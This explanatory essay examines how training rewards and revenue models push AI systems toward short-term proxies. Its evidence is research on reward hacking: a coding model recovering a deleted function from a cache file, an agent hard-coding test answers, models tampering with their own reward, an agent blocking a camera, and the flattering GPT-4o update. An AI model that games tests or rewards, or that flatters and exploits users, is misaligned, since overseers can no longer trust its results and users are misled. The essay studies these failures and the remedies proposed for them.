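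Cursor trained Composer 2 mainly on simulated coding sessions. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that staff noticed the model had begun to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use only the terminal and ignore its other tools, and that they added rewards to correct such habits. To train Composer 2.5, Cursor deleted features from working programs and rewarded the model for rebuilding them. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the workarounds grew more sophisticated as the model improved. In one case, which monitoring tools caught, the model found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered the signature of a deleted function.

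User feedback helps most with faults that users can see and engineers haven't thought to measure, and least with faults that take a long time to show. Composer receives its feedback within about an hour. Suppose it writes code that hides an error instead of fixing it, and the program loses a customer's data three months later. The user is satisfied in the first hour, and the edit stays in the codebase, perhaps because nobody has any reason to look at it. By the time anyone complains, a five-hour training cycle will have run about 430 times, each time counting that kind of edit as a success. The shoppers who liked a chatbot's advice until they learned what they had bought also judged too early, though over a shorter period.

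Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become slower and rarer as agents take on longer background jobs and return to the user every few hours or less. They think it will also be "crisper", because the user will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. That should help with faults that show up when someone runs the whole program. But longer jobs make credit assignment harder, and Composer 2.5 already had to learn from attempts hundreds of thousands of tokens long. Cursor partly addressed this by inserting a hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the point where the model went wrong, and training the model to behave the same way without the hint.

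Hours are still much shorter than the months it takes to find out whether software is easy to maintain. Cursor addresses part of this gap outside the training loop. In a talk summarized in AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), Lee Robinson described an outer loop in which complaints, staff reports and comparisons between versions determine the next round of training tasks. This combines a fast signal inside the training loop with slower human judgment outside it, much as recommender companies do.

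### Do better models cheat less?

A more capable model could be better at finding flaws in its reward, but it could also be better at the task and so have less need to exploit them. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports both possibilities.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own, while hidden tests used the features together, as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test would do both in one query. The paper calls the difference between the pass rates on the visible and hidden tests the reward hacking gap.

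Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. Every model also had a gap, though stronger models had smaller ones. The gap grew with program size. Among the worst tenth of runs, it rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code length, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. One agent that was asked to write a compiler produced 2,900 lines of code that looked up the answers to the visible tests.

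That agent was plainly cheating. Most of the gap is harder to interpret, because an agent that honestly tries and fails to make the features work together gets the same score as one that never tried, so weaker models would show larger gaps even if no model cheated. Either way, a developer who sees only the visible tests cannot detect the gap.

Studies that look for cheating more directly have mixed results. *EvilGenie* (2025) found less of it in more capable Anthropic reasoning models, but OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 cheated at a higher rate when problems were ambiguous. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters exploited its reward in 8% of cases after training, while models with 7 to 8 billion did so in 45% to 50%. The larger models had also learned to predict what the evaluator would accept, which the small one mostly hadn't.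 *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested models with up to 32 billion parameters and found that larger size and a better reward both reduced hacking. The rate was still 11.9% with the largest model, the better reward and clean data.

Plausibly, very weak models can't find the exploit, somewhat stronger ones can, and even stronger ones can often earn the reward honestly. The rate of cheating would then depend on how hard the task is for the particular model. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) supports this, since most of the five leading models it tested cheated more as tasks became harder. Better models will not bring the rate down for long if developers keep giving them harder work. Few tasks are harder to do honestly than raising a company's profit over a year.

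Honest behavior also has to earn the reward for training to reinforce it. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models on the ratings of simulated users, half of whom preferred answers that felt good now but did harm later. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated those users than the others.

| Setting | Harmful behavior | Correlation with model size |
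|---|---|---|
| A life coach hears about an existing problem | Encouraging it | −0.84 |
| A general chatbot is asked about a new risk, such as smoking to stay thin | Encouraging it | +0.81 |
| A chatbot answers political questions | Echoing the user's ideology | +0.72 |

With the life coach, larger models found kind and sensible replies that even the susceptible users rated highly. In the other two settings, larger models were better at exploiting users. The researchers trace the reversal to details such as whether the model had a therapist's role and whether it had to infer a user's susceptibility from style. The largest model had only 14 billion parameters, and a language model played the users, so these correlations may have different signs in today's best systems. Still, this experiment comes closest to the concern about delayed outcomes, and it gives no general reason to expect that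 a bigger model will protect a user from a short-sighted reward. Most standard safety tests didn't predict which models would behave harmfully.

### When cheating spreads

A ranker that learns to favor clickbait doesn't get worse at anything else, because it only ranks. But a language model uses the same network for everything. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that reward hacking generalizes widely.

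Eshuijs and colleagues describe two of the main studies. Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on exploits that were easy to find, and the models then used more serious ones they hadn't been trained on, including tampering with their own reward. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that models that learned to cheat in real production training environments then behaved worse in safety tests and realistic agent tasks. More varied safety training was one remedy that worked. Eshuijs and colleagues note that both studies used closed models and reported few training details, so outsiders can't easily check how general the effect is.

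If a habit learned from a flawed reward generalizes, the reward does much more harm in a language model than in a feed. YouTube could rank videos by clicks for years, get too much clickbait, and then change the formula. A developer that trains a model on quarterly profit for a year and discovers that it has been misleading suppliers may find that it also gives misleading medical advice.

### Short horizons with a farsighted judge

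If long horizons reward plans that nobody intended, a developer can shorten them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose doing this without making the agent short-sighted. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favors the action that maximizes

reward now + expected rewards later

Under their method, it favors the action that maximizes

reward now + an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later

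The overseer can be a person, a model or a lengthy research project. It must judge whether the action looks like a good idea without using what happened afterwards. The agent can still learn long plans, but only plans whose individual steps make sense to the overseer.

The researchers tested this on a model that first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An evaluator scored the tests for correctness but not thoroughness. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests because they made the second step easy. It got a high measured reward, but its code did badly on proper tests. With the short horizon, the model got no credit in the first step for making the second step easy. It got a lower measured reward but wrote better code, although both versions received the same feedback. The result is somewhat artificial because the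 researchers had to instruct the model to act as a bad programmer at the start so that training had room to improve it.

A second experiment used a small grid in which an agent earned a point for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a block going in, so an agent that first blocked the camera's view could score twice. As the horizon lengthened, the agent moved from the intended behavior to blocking the camera. With less accurate estimates from the overseer, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but over a range of horizons it still did the task without blocking the camera.

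Recommender companies arrived at a similar arrangement without planning it. Facebook's ranker predicted immediate responses, and staff added quality terms because they judged that clickbait would do damage later. The ranker itself never learned to plan for retention, which may partly explain why its faults were so ordinary.

The method has a drawback for training on delayed outcomes, because an agent can't learn a good strategy that its overseer doesn't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in a 2016 game, which experts first took for a blunder. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from consequences for this reason. The two proposals are nearly opposite, and the choice between them depends on how far a developer trusts its measure of the outcome. The score in Go is a perfect measure, but a quarter's profit doesn't account for customers who will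 leave next year.

Short horizons also don't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing code that hard-codes the expected answers or flattering the overseer. Hindsight ratings address that kind of cheating, but Farquhar and colleagues object to them because they bring real or simulated consequences back into the reward. They don't recommend their own method for current systems, where they think better monitoring is enough.

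### A model can be told what the number is for

The case against expecting language models to turn out worse than recommenders starts with the fact that developers can tell a language model what a metric is meant to measure. For example, a developer can explain that the customer wants a business that will still be healthy in two years, and that quarterly profit is only a way of checking. Nobody can explain to a click predictor that clicks are supposed to indicate enjoyment.

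Telling models to follow the rules reduced cheating in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* but didn't end it, and when models kept a memory between games, those that had started cheating tended to continue. *EvilGenie* found far more cheating on ambiguous problems than on clear ones, so spelling out the goal should remove some of it. But if training repeatedly rewards a model for ignoring an instruction, the model will learn to ignore it. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that further reinforcement learning did not correct failures caused by a bad proxy, and attributed those failures to optimizing the proxy rather than to particular training choices.

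A capable model can also judge long-run effects. For example, it can read a piece of advice and predict that restaurants will leave if deliveries fall short. This ability would make it a useful overseer for the short-horizon method. Forecasters trained on events with known outcomes are natural candidates for this role, since their training never rewarded them for influencing events. Past records are a poor guide to untried actions, but even rough predictions were useful in the grid experiment.

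So far, models are better at recognizing delayed effects than at acting on them, as the wholesaler simulation showed. An agent with this weakness is bad at running a business, and it would be equally bad at a long-term scheme to make customers dependent or easier to predict. Rewarding the quarter's profit is meant to train the weakness away, but a model that learned to follow through would be better at carrying out such a scheme as well as at running the business.

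## What developers are paid and pressed to optimize

The developer chooses whether training rewards a thumbs-up or a quarter's profit, and how long to wait for the result. Both choices depend partly on who pays the developer and on what those people can see before they pay.

### What advertising rewarded

A feed that sells advertising earns roughly

revenue = time spent × ads per minute × price per ad

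The usual explanation for ranking by engagement is that a ranking team can raise the first term, but people who worked on these systems explain it a little differently. In a separate note, Cunningham, lead author of the paper on the seven-platform workshop, writes that company leaders care most about long-run retention and would give up a lot of engagement to get it. Most listed platforms report active users every quarter, and Cunningham knows of none that reports total engagement. Companies give teams short-term engagement targets mainly because engagement is easier to measure, so the short horizon comes at least as much from how companies manage their staff as from what advertisers want.

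Advertisers sometimes push platforms to accept lower engagement. Abuse, nudity and hyper-partisan politics often raise both engagement and retention, yet platforms pay to reduce them. According to Cunningham, moderation often makes up around 5% of a platform's total costs, although the effects on retention are typically 0.1% or less. Platforms accept slightly lower engagement and retention partly for moral reasons and partly to avoid trouble with advertisers, app stores, regulators and the press.

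Platforms also value engagement because one person's comment makes the service more attractive to everyone else, so a platform will accept slightly lower retention to get more comments. This reason hardly applies to a private chat with a chatbot, where a user's extra messages don't benefit anyone else.

### How little users react to ads

If people left a service that showed too many ads, the service would have a reason to show fewer. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, measured how much ads affect people's use of Facebook. They recruited 1,810 US users, who installed an extension in their desktop browsers. Ads normally made up about one in eight items in the feed. After six weeks of recording, the extension hid most ads from one group for about 19 weeks.

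Over the first six weeks, these users saw 82% fewer ads and spent only 6% more time on Facebook. The effect didn't grow later. The elasticity (the percentage change in time for each 1% change in ads) was below 0.1, and an earlier nine-year experiment on Facebook found 0.094. The extension only removed ads, but if the elasticity were also 0.1 when ads are added, showing twice as many ads per minute would cut time spent by about 7% and raise the number of ads people see by about 87%.

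For another group, the extension kept the number of ads the same but replaced them with ads that Facebook had chosen for other people. Their time on Facebook eventually fell by 13%. Users seem to mind irrelevant ads more than ads in general, which gives a company with this business model a good reason to learn about each user.

One reading is that ads do users little harm. Hiding them didn't change how much people wanted to be paid to give up Facebook for four weeks. In Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' simulations, Facebook earns about as much from ads as from subscriptions, and users are better off with ads. But the simulations hold content quality constant, and the main complaint about advertising is its effect on content. The researchers also recruited participants through Facebook ads, so the sample may be unusually tolerant of ads.

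On either reading, a developer tracking retention would have little warning that its ads were bothering people. Chatbot users might react more strongly, because they usually arrive with a task and can take it to a rival.

### Who can refuse to pay

Other ways of earning money differ in whether the person who lives with the slow outcome is also the one who pays.

| How the developer earns | Who learns the slow outcome | Can that party withhold payment? |
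|---|---|---|
| Subscription | The subscriber, if they connect it to the advice | Only for future months |
| Payment per use | The customer | Only for future work |
| Business contract | The client's managers, some of the time | Usually at renewal |
| Payment by result | Both sides, if the contract names that outcome | Yes, until the contract counts the result as delivered |
| Advertising | The user | No, because the user pays nothing |

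The produce wholesaler with a $20 monthly subscription has paid $60 by the time its restaurant customers leave. The owner can cancel, but first has to suspect that the advice was to blame. A flat fee does, however, discourage the developer from prolonging use the way feeds do. Each extra conversation adds computing costs but no revenue, so the developer profits more from quick, useful answers.

Payment per use has become the largest source of income for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) quotes the company's expectation that such payments will remain "the substantial majority of total revenue". A developer that charges for each piece of text could gain from long-winded answers, but customers can compare bills. Rijo's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors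 its newer model had cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Claude Opus 5. The figure comes from a document meant to sell shares, but it suggests that buyers watch the price of finished work. They see that price immediately but may not learn for months whether the work was any good.

Large clients have more leverage. Anthropic's five biggest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The company also discloses a slow measure, the change in customers' spending over a full year. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that a group of customers who spent $100 a year earlier now spend about $900, after accounting for those who cut back or left. In a boom, though, this growth mostly reflects companies finding more uses for AI, and it can't be used to identify which answers helped.

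Even payment by result, which seems to tie developers most closely to the delayed outcome, requires a contract that defines a result that arrives soon enough to invoice. Suppose a developer earns a fee for each request its customer-service agent resolves, and a request counts as resolved if the customer doesn't write back within three days. The developer also earns the fee when the agent makes a customer give up. A longer window would catch more of these cases, but the developer would wait longer for its money, and its pay would depend more on events it doesn't control. For example, good advice changes a wholesaler's quarterly profit much less than ordinary fluctuations do, so a share of that profit would depend mostly on luck. A developer with thousands of such clients could average out the fluctuations, but what each client pays would still depend on them.

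When advertising funds a chatbot, the advertiser is the one who can withhold payment, and it tracks sales of its product rather than the results of the chatbot's advice. If the chatbot recommends a bad stock policy above a refrigerator ad, the advertiser wants to know whether the refrigerator sold.

### Which assistants carry ads

Sam Altman once called advertising a "last resort" for OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click*. OpenAI announced ads in January 2026 and began testing them in the United States the next month. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) describes labeled ads below the answer on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan, and no ads on the more expensive plans. Free users can opt out of ads in exchange for lower daily limits, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*.

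OpenAI's ad business has grown quickly. Its annualized revenue was $1 billion in August. In early December the finance chief, Sarah Friar, put it at $2 billion before the Cyber Monday sales and $3 billion after them, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Shopping holidays inflate such figures. Ads are still a small part of OpenAI's income, since it expects about $35 billion in total revenue for 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August.

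In most of these campaigns, advertisers now either pay by the click or aim for an outcome such as a purchase, as OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) explains. Tracking tools on advertisers' websites help to measure those outcomes. Advertisers look at the outcomes, and MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) mentions agencies complaining in August that they weren't seeing results. So OpenAI has a way to learn what some people did after a conversation, but it built this for the ads, and no such tool reports whether the wholesaler kept its restaurants.

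Google already shows ads in AI Mode, the conversational part of its search engine. Business Today's *Google’s Search growth slips to 12%* describes their expansion to other countries and, in the United States, to conversations with several turns. Google has also started testing ads for people who connect their other apps to AI Mode, a group it had previously excluded, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Coming To AI Mode With Personal Intelligence*. It may also bring ads to the separate Gemini app. Dosi (2026), in *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni*, reports that a Google DeepMind job advertisement revealed plans for ads based on users' conversations. In January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said there were no plans for ads in Gemini, according to iProfesional's *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats*.

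Anthropic has promised to keep ads out of Claude, and it ran a Super Bowl commercial mocking ads in chatbots. MacRumors' *Anthropic Promises Claude Will Remain Ad-Free* (2026) notes that the company kept the option to revisit the decision, provided it explains why.

### What the companies say they measure

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success. It says it cares more about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for", and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. When it later announced ads, it pledged not to optimize for time spent.

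In the same 2025 post, OpenAI says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and treats this as a sign of usefulness. This is retention, which leaders of recommender companies already cared about most. Giving up time spent as a goal therefore separates OpenAI from the feeds less than it seems to. The other goal, whether people did what they came for, would be a real departure, but OpenAI doesn't explain in the post how it measures that.

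Anthropic, by contrast, argues in *Claude is a space to think* that even ads kept separate from the answers would create an incentive to increase how long people use Claude and how often they return, and that neither is necessarily a sign of real help. Both companies have a point. A programmer who comes back every morning is probably getting work done, but return visits are much weaker evidence of benefit when a lonely person talks to a chatbot every night.

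An opinion column republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026) predicted that OpenAI would find its pledge about time spent harder to keep than its other promises about ads. Users can see whether an ad is labeled, but they cannot check what a training run rewarded.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into these problems in April 2025, about nine months before it announced ads. An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, caused it to flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

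OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of the company's two accounts, describes an update that made its model more flattering. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

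Invented numbers show how an extra signal can do this. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs count with weight *w*, the totals are

candid = 0.8 + 0.5*w*

flattering = 0.6 + 0.9*w*

Candor wins when *w* is below 0.5 and loses to flattery when it is above. The ratings could be useful on most prompts and still make flattery win on these.

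OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the sycophantic update. Its standard test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test (a randomized comparison with the old version) seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy. It relied on the test results over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

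OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night staff changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Everyone had the update for about three days before the rollback began, whereas Facebook took more than two years to weaken one part of its formula.

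The start of the episode closely fits the recommender pattern, since a change did well on a fast signal and in a short test, but the company soon regretted it. The episode is also evidence against blaming advertising alone. ChatGPT had no ads, yet its developer still gave too much weight to immediate approval, because thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are plentiful and seem to measure quality.

The ending fits less well, because people noticed the fault by reading what the model wrote, not through a holdout or a 60-day measure. A few had noticed it before the release. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. But neither account offers evidence that users would have left. When Chai selected its chatbots' replies for users' immediate reactions, more people came back after a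 month, so a flattering GPT‑4o might have done well on retention too.

The remedies in the second account seem more likely to work. OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an early trial for volunteers, and committed to blocking a release over the model's behavior even when the A/B results are good. Like Facebook's quality terms, this lets staff overrule a metric they have reason to distrust, but only if someone notices the problem. The April model was so flattering that the fault was obvious within days, and a version half as flattering might have stayed in use for months.

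### Lawsuits as a delayed cost

A court can make a developer pay for delayed harm even when the person harmed was never a paying customer. Recommender platforms and language model developers face different legal risks. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents people from suing a platform as the publisher of what its users post. It doesn't protect content that the company helped to create, so it probably doesn't cover text that a company's own model generates. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested this in 2023, during the Supreme Court argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*.

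In the best-known early case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her 14-year-old son, who used the company's chatbots, died by suicide in February 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, almost two years after the death. Adam Raine died in April 2025 at age 16, and his parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that it had designed GPT-4o to foster psychological dependence. OpenAI denies responsibility. Raine died two weeks before the sycophantic update, so the case concerns earlier versions of the model.

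Platforms can also be held liable, because plaintiffs have begun to sue over the design of the apps instead of the posts on them. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in one such case.

Lawsuits are too rare and slow to train on, but they can affect which versions a company is willing to release. Blame is also easier to trace with a chatbot, which leaves a complete record of what it wrote to one person, than in a feed of thousands of other people's posts. Legal pressure mainly discourages severe harm. A wholesaler who lost some customers after poor advice would have trouble proving that the advice was the cause, and the developer's terms of service probably limit what the wholesaler could recover.

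European regulators can require developers to address risks before anyone is hurt. On August 31, 2026, the EU designated ChatGPT as a very large service under its Digital Services Act, making it the first chatbot with that status. According to Mint's *OpenAI’s ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days*, OpenAI has four months to comply with duties that include identifying and reducing risks to users' physical and mental well-being. To do that properly, it would have to measure effects that appear later than a user's thumbs-up rating.

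### Competition and payment for finished work

The argument that competition will bring back engagement optimization rests mostly on how quickly companies have changed their minds about advertising. OpenAI had called ads a last resort, but they reached a billion-dollar revenue rate less than 200 days after it introduced them. Google is preparing ads it had said it wasn't planning. Anthropic argues from the history of other products that advertising incentives tend to expand once a company accepts them. Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* points to Anthropic's coming stock market listing and heavy financial commitments, which may put pressure on its own refusal to run ads.

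These reversals show that competition changes what companies sell, but not that it has changed what the models learn. OpenAI says that ads don't influence answers. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, proposes that regulators require independent audits and a strict separation between the teams that optimize ads and those that align the model. Audits would help because outsiders currently have to rely on the companies' own statements.

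Ads could influence ChatGPT's training even if OpenAI kept its advertising team strictly separate from that work. Users on the free and Go plans make up the vast majority of ChatGPT's audience, so they probably also supply most of the ratings and usage data. If OpenAI chooses between versions partly by how often people return, these users' habits will count heavily in the choice. Ads make each of their return visits worth more to the company.

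The opposing view is that customers who pay for finished work will hold developers to results that take longer to appear. This view fits where the larger sums come from, since Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, mostly from payment per use. A business that pays for working software has no reason to reward a model for keeping its programmers chatting. Paying for work therefore does seem to improve what the proxy measures.

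Payment by customers has done less to make developers wait for later outcomes. Cursor's customers pay for help with their code, yet Cursor still trains on reactions that arrive within about an hour. Buyers usually pay on delivery, before faults that take time to emerge can be seen. To get developers to optimize for later outcomes, customers would have to delay payment, for example through a contract that held back a fifth of the fee until day 90. Developers have little reason to offer such terms while customers are increasing their spending without them.
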